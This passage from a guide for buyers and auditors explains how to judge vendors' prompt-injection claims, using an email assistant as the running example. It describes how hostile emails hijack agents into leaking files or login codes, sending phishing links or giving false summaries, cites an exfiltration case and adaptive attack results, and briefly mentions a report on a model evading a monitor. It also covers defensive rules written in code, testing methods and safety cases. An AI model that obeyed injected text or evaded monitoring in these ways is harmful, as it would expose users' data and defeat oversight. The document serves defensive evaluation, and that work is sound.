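The vendor could then claim that attackers succeeded in no more than two of the 40 scenarios, and an outside tester could prove it wrong.

The type of attacker is the easiest detail for a vendor to leave vague. Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven types, including someone who tampers with a plug-in before the customer installs it and an insider who can change the product's settings. If the vendor tested only against strangers who send email, it should state that its claim doesn't cover the other types.

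Results for one use of a model may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer of an email assistant would learn almost nothing useful from the coding result alone. VentureBeat advises treating a product as untested if the vendor has no figure for the buyer's kind of use.

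Settings can matter as much. In Cisco's tests, which used conversations where the user kept pressing the model, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. These attacks were closer to jailbreaks than to hostile email. But in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards, 0.5% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and none with it off. A buyer therefore can't assume that a setting that helped one product will help another.

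*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for injection, is a good example of how to report such details. It gives the exact identifier of every model and the limit on the length of each run. It also discloses that the agents had no system prompt unless the defence under test supplied one, so a vendor whose product has a long system prompt would need its own test.

### Auditing the email assistant

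As in the test for settings, the auditor assumes that a hostile email has completely deceived the model, then lists the worst that the assistant could do with its access to mail and files. A useful source of ideas is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Adapted to this product, the list might be:

- send confidential files to the attacker
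- send the attacker a login code from the inbox, which may open the user's other accounts
- send phishing links to everyone the user is meeting that day
- delete files and demand a ransom for them
- run a malicious program on the user's computer
- give the user a false summary

The auditor then crosses off every item that code prevents. If the assistant has read-only access to files and no tool that runs programs, the auditor crosses off the fourth and fifth items.

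An auditor can test whether the file service blocks forbidden commands by temporarily replacing the model with a short script that issues them. If the service rejects a delete command from the script, it will also reject one from a deceived model. The auditor doesn't have to invent a clever attack, because the script already issues the commands an attacker would want the model to issue.

Buyers who can't replace the model can, as ordinary users, ask the assistant to delete a test file and then read the log. If the log contains a delete command that the file service refused, a limit in code blocked the deletion. If it contains no delete command, the model itself declined the request, and an attacker might get it to comply. A vendor that won't provide the log should at least provide an independent report of the same test.

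A limit may also have an opening its designers overlooked. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that restricted which addresses it could contact. But the permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service, and VentureBeat reports that researchers at the security firm PromptArmor got the agent to send out a user's confidential files through that service. An auditor should check what an attacker could do with each permitted address.

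For the harms that remain, the auditor needs an estimate. If the company's staff receive *N* hostile emails a year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is *Np*. With a million hostile emails and a rate of 0.2%, that makes

1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the 0.2% is Opus 5's rate for single attempts using attacks from a contest, and most hostile emails today aren't aimed at an AI assistant. But if 20,000 of the million were copies of one message that works half the time, that message alone would succeed 10,000 times.

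The total also counts a misleading sentence and a stolen contract equally. In CAISI's own test, the average success rate across five attacker goals was 57%, but rates varied widely by goal. Stealing a large amount of data had a low rate, though CAISI warns against neglecting it for that reason. The auditor should therefore estimate each harm separately. The table does this with invented numbers, and its last column shows the effect of a new rule in code: once the assistant has read untrusted text, the mail tool refuses any address the user has never written to.

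| Harm | Successes a year | Cost of each | Yearly cost | Yearly cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False summary | 1,900 | $10 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Phishing link sent to a colleague | 90 | $1,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| File or login code sent to a new address | 10 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The ten leaks make up only 0.5% of the successful attacks but about 95% of the cost. The rule would prevent these leaks even if every hostile email fooled the model. Halving the vendor's attack success rate instead would have cut the cost by only about half.

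The other two harms remain, because emails to colleagues don't go to new addresses and a false summary doesn't have to be emailed. They could increase if attackers who can no longer steal files turn to phishing instead.

Some leaks also remain. An attacker could send a harmless question, wait for the user to answer, and then attack from an address that is no longer new. He could also break into a regular supplier's account and attack from there. A stricter rule could allow attachments only to people the user has approved to receive files.

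The auditor also has to check how the software decides that an address is new. If the assistant can edit the contact list the rule relies on, a hostile email could make it add the attacker's address before sending anything to it. If the assistant saves a note after reading a hostile email, the software must still treat that note as untrusted the next day.

A rule on email doesn't stop data from leaking by other routes. Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg showed that an agent with access to internal documents and web search can leak company data through its searches, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*. The email assistant in this example has no web search, but many real ones do.

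The rule would also stop the assistant from answering a new customer by itself, because the user would have to type or approve the address. For most offices, this seems a minor inconvenience compared with the most expensive item in the table.

### Which evidence fits which claim?

"The assistant cannot send files to a new address" is a claim about how the product is built, so the right evidence is a design review and tests of the code. The reviewer traces every route from the model's output to the outside world and checks that each passes through the rule that blocks new addresses. The tester then tries edge cases, such as a mailing list that includes an outsider. A thousand failed prompt injections would add very little evidence, because the model may simply have ignored them, in which case they didn't test the rule.

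Mathematical proof is the strongest evidence of this kind. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies leaks from agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. It compares such an agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan, and proves when limits on what the reference agent discloses also apply to the real one. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified the theory and its case studies, which total about 31,600 lines.

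These proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses every tool call, such as many email assistants, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. A vendor whose product is covered would still have to show that the software it ships matches the design in the proof.

"Fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" is a claim about probability, and it needs tests by skilled outsiders who adapt their attacks to the product. In a careful, small-scale example described by CAISI, its staff and attackers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random selection of the AgentDojo benchmark's office tasks. They then measured success on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

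Testing an attack on tasks that were set aside matters because it may work only on the example it was written for. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the victim's agent is doing. The model dates from October 2024, so the figures are out of date, but a buyer could still ask for a test with the same design.

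CAISI also repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The attacks stayed the same, so the increase came only from variation in the model's responses. An attacker who also rewrote the message after each failure might have succeeded more often. A thorough test would measure success rates both for repeating the same attack and for rewriting it after each failure.

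*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), which draws on a study of 14 models, combines adaptive attacks with changing one variable at a time. A tester who changes the model, the filter and the system prompt at once can't tell which of them made the difference. But changing only the model is hard to combine with adaptive attacks, because an attacker who adapts to each model also changes the message, and keeping the message constant makes the test static. The best compromise is probably to give attackers the same time and number of attempts against each model.

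*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an agent that succeeds in controlled tests may not remain secure when it repeatedly fetches and reworks hostile text, as an email assistant may do.

Buyers should also ask how long the attackers kept trying. In the long attacks that Deep and colleagues ran, the attacker typically got almost nothing for many rounds and then extracted the secrets in a single round.

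### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. If the vendor replaces the model, rewords the system prompt or retrains the filter, the old attack success rate no longer describes the product. A rule in code doesn't depend on the model, so a new model gives no reason to doubt it. But adding a tool such as web search to the email assistant does give reason for doubt, because files may leak through the new tool even though the rule on email hasn't changed.

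Attackers change as well. Google scanned archived copies of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Still, *N* in the auditor's estimate can rise while the product stays the same, so it makes sense to repeat adaptive tests at fixed intervals as well as after the product changes.

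Cisco proposes that vendors hold back a new model for review if its success rate for attackers rises by more than three percentage points on the kinds of attack that succeed most often. That threshold is reasonable for rates in the tens of per cent, but much too lenient for a product that starts at 0.2%. Its rate could rise to 3.1% without triggering a review, and 31,000 of the million hostile emails would then succeed instead of 2,000.

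Smaller changes are hard to detect. Suppose an update doubles the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the vendor tests each version with 1,000 independent attempts. On average, two attempts would succeed against the old version and four against the new one. But by chance alone, about one in seven such tests of the old version would also produce four or more successes. A vendor that claims a very low rate therefore needs very large tests to show that an update hasn't raised it.

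### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues the claims, arguments and evidence that AI developers can use. Some claims, for example, hold only under stated constraints. For the email assistant, such a claim might be that no outsider's email can cause a file to reach a new address, provided that nobody connects a web tool. The argument could have four parts:

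1. Every outgoing message passes through the rule on new addresses. A design review supports this.
2. The rule refuses new addresses once the assistant has read untrusted text. Tests with the scripted model support this.
3. The assistant can't edit the list of known addresses. The permissions on the list support this.
4. Files have no other way out. An inventory of every tool, including calendar invitations and links in answers, supports this.

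Laying out the argument this way makes it easy to spot a mismatch between a claim and its evidence. Nobody could reasonably support the second part with an attack success rate. Comparisons also belong in a safety case, but evidence that a new model resists attacks better than the old one supports only the claim that it is better.

The fourth part will usually be the weakest, because a vendor can't document a way out that it has overlooked. A reviewer should therefore make their own list of the product's tools before reading the vendor's argument.

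A good safety case also states the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work lists several, including a score above 60% on a test of whether a model can carry out suspicious tasks without a monitor noticing. The report concerns a model with harmful goals of its own, not prompt injection, but VentureBeat sensibly suggests that buyers ask every vendor of agents for similar conditions. For the email assistant, these conditions could include a new tool, a new way of storing memories or a working attack from an outside researcher.

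### When is a low success rate good enough?

Expected harm is a good guide when each successful attack does little damage and the user can undo it. Suppose an assistant sorts newsletters into folders and can do nothing else. If it marks a hostile newsletter as important, the user loses a few seconds. Even 2,000 such errors a year across a large company would hardly justify an expensive redesign, so a tested attack success rate of 0.2% is good enough.

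In a Help Net Security article, Forcepoint similarly calls a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, and a high-impact target if it can send email or make payments. That distinction is a sound starting point, but the consequences of a successful attack matter more than the type of tool, since even a false summary can do serious harm.

An average success rate is a poor guide when a single successful attack would be intolerable. Suppose a police unit uses the email assistant, which can open a file listing the addresses of protected witnesses. If the unit receives ten hostile emails a year and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 2% a year. A newsletter company would readily accept that risk, but it is far too high for the police unit because nobody can make the addresses secret again once they are exposed. The unit should keep the file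 where the assistant has no permission to open it.
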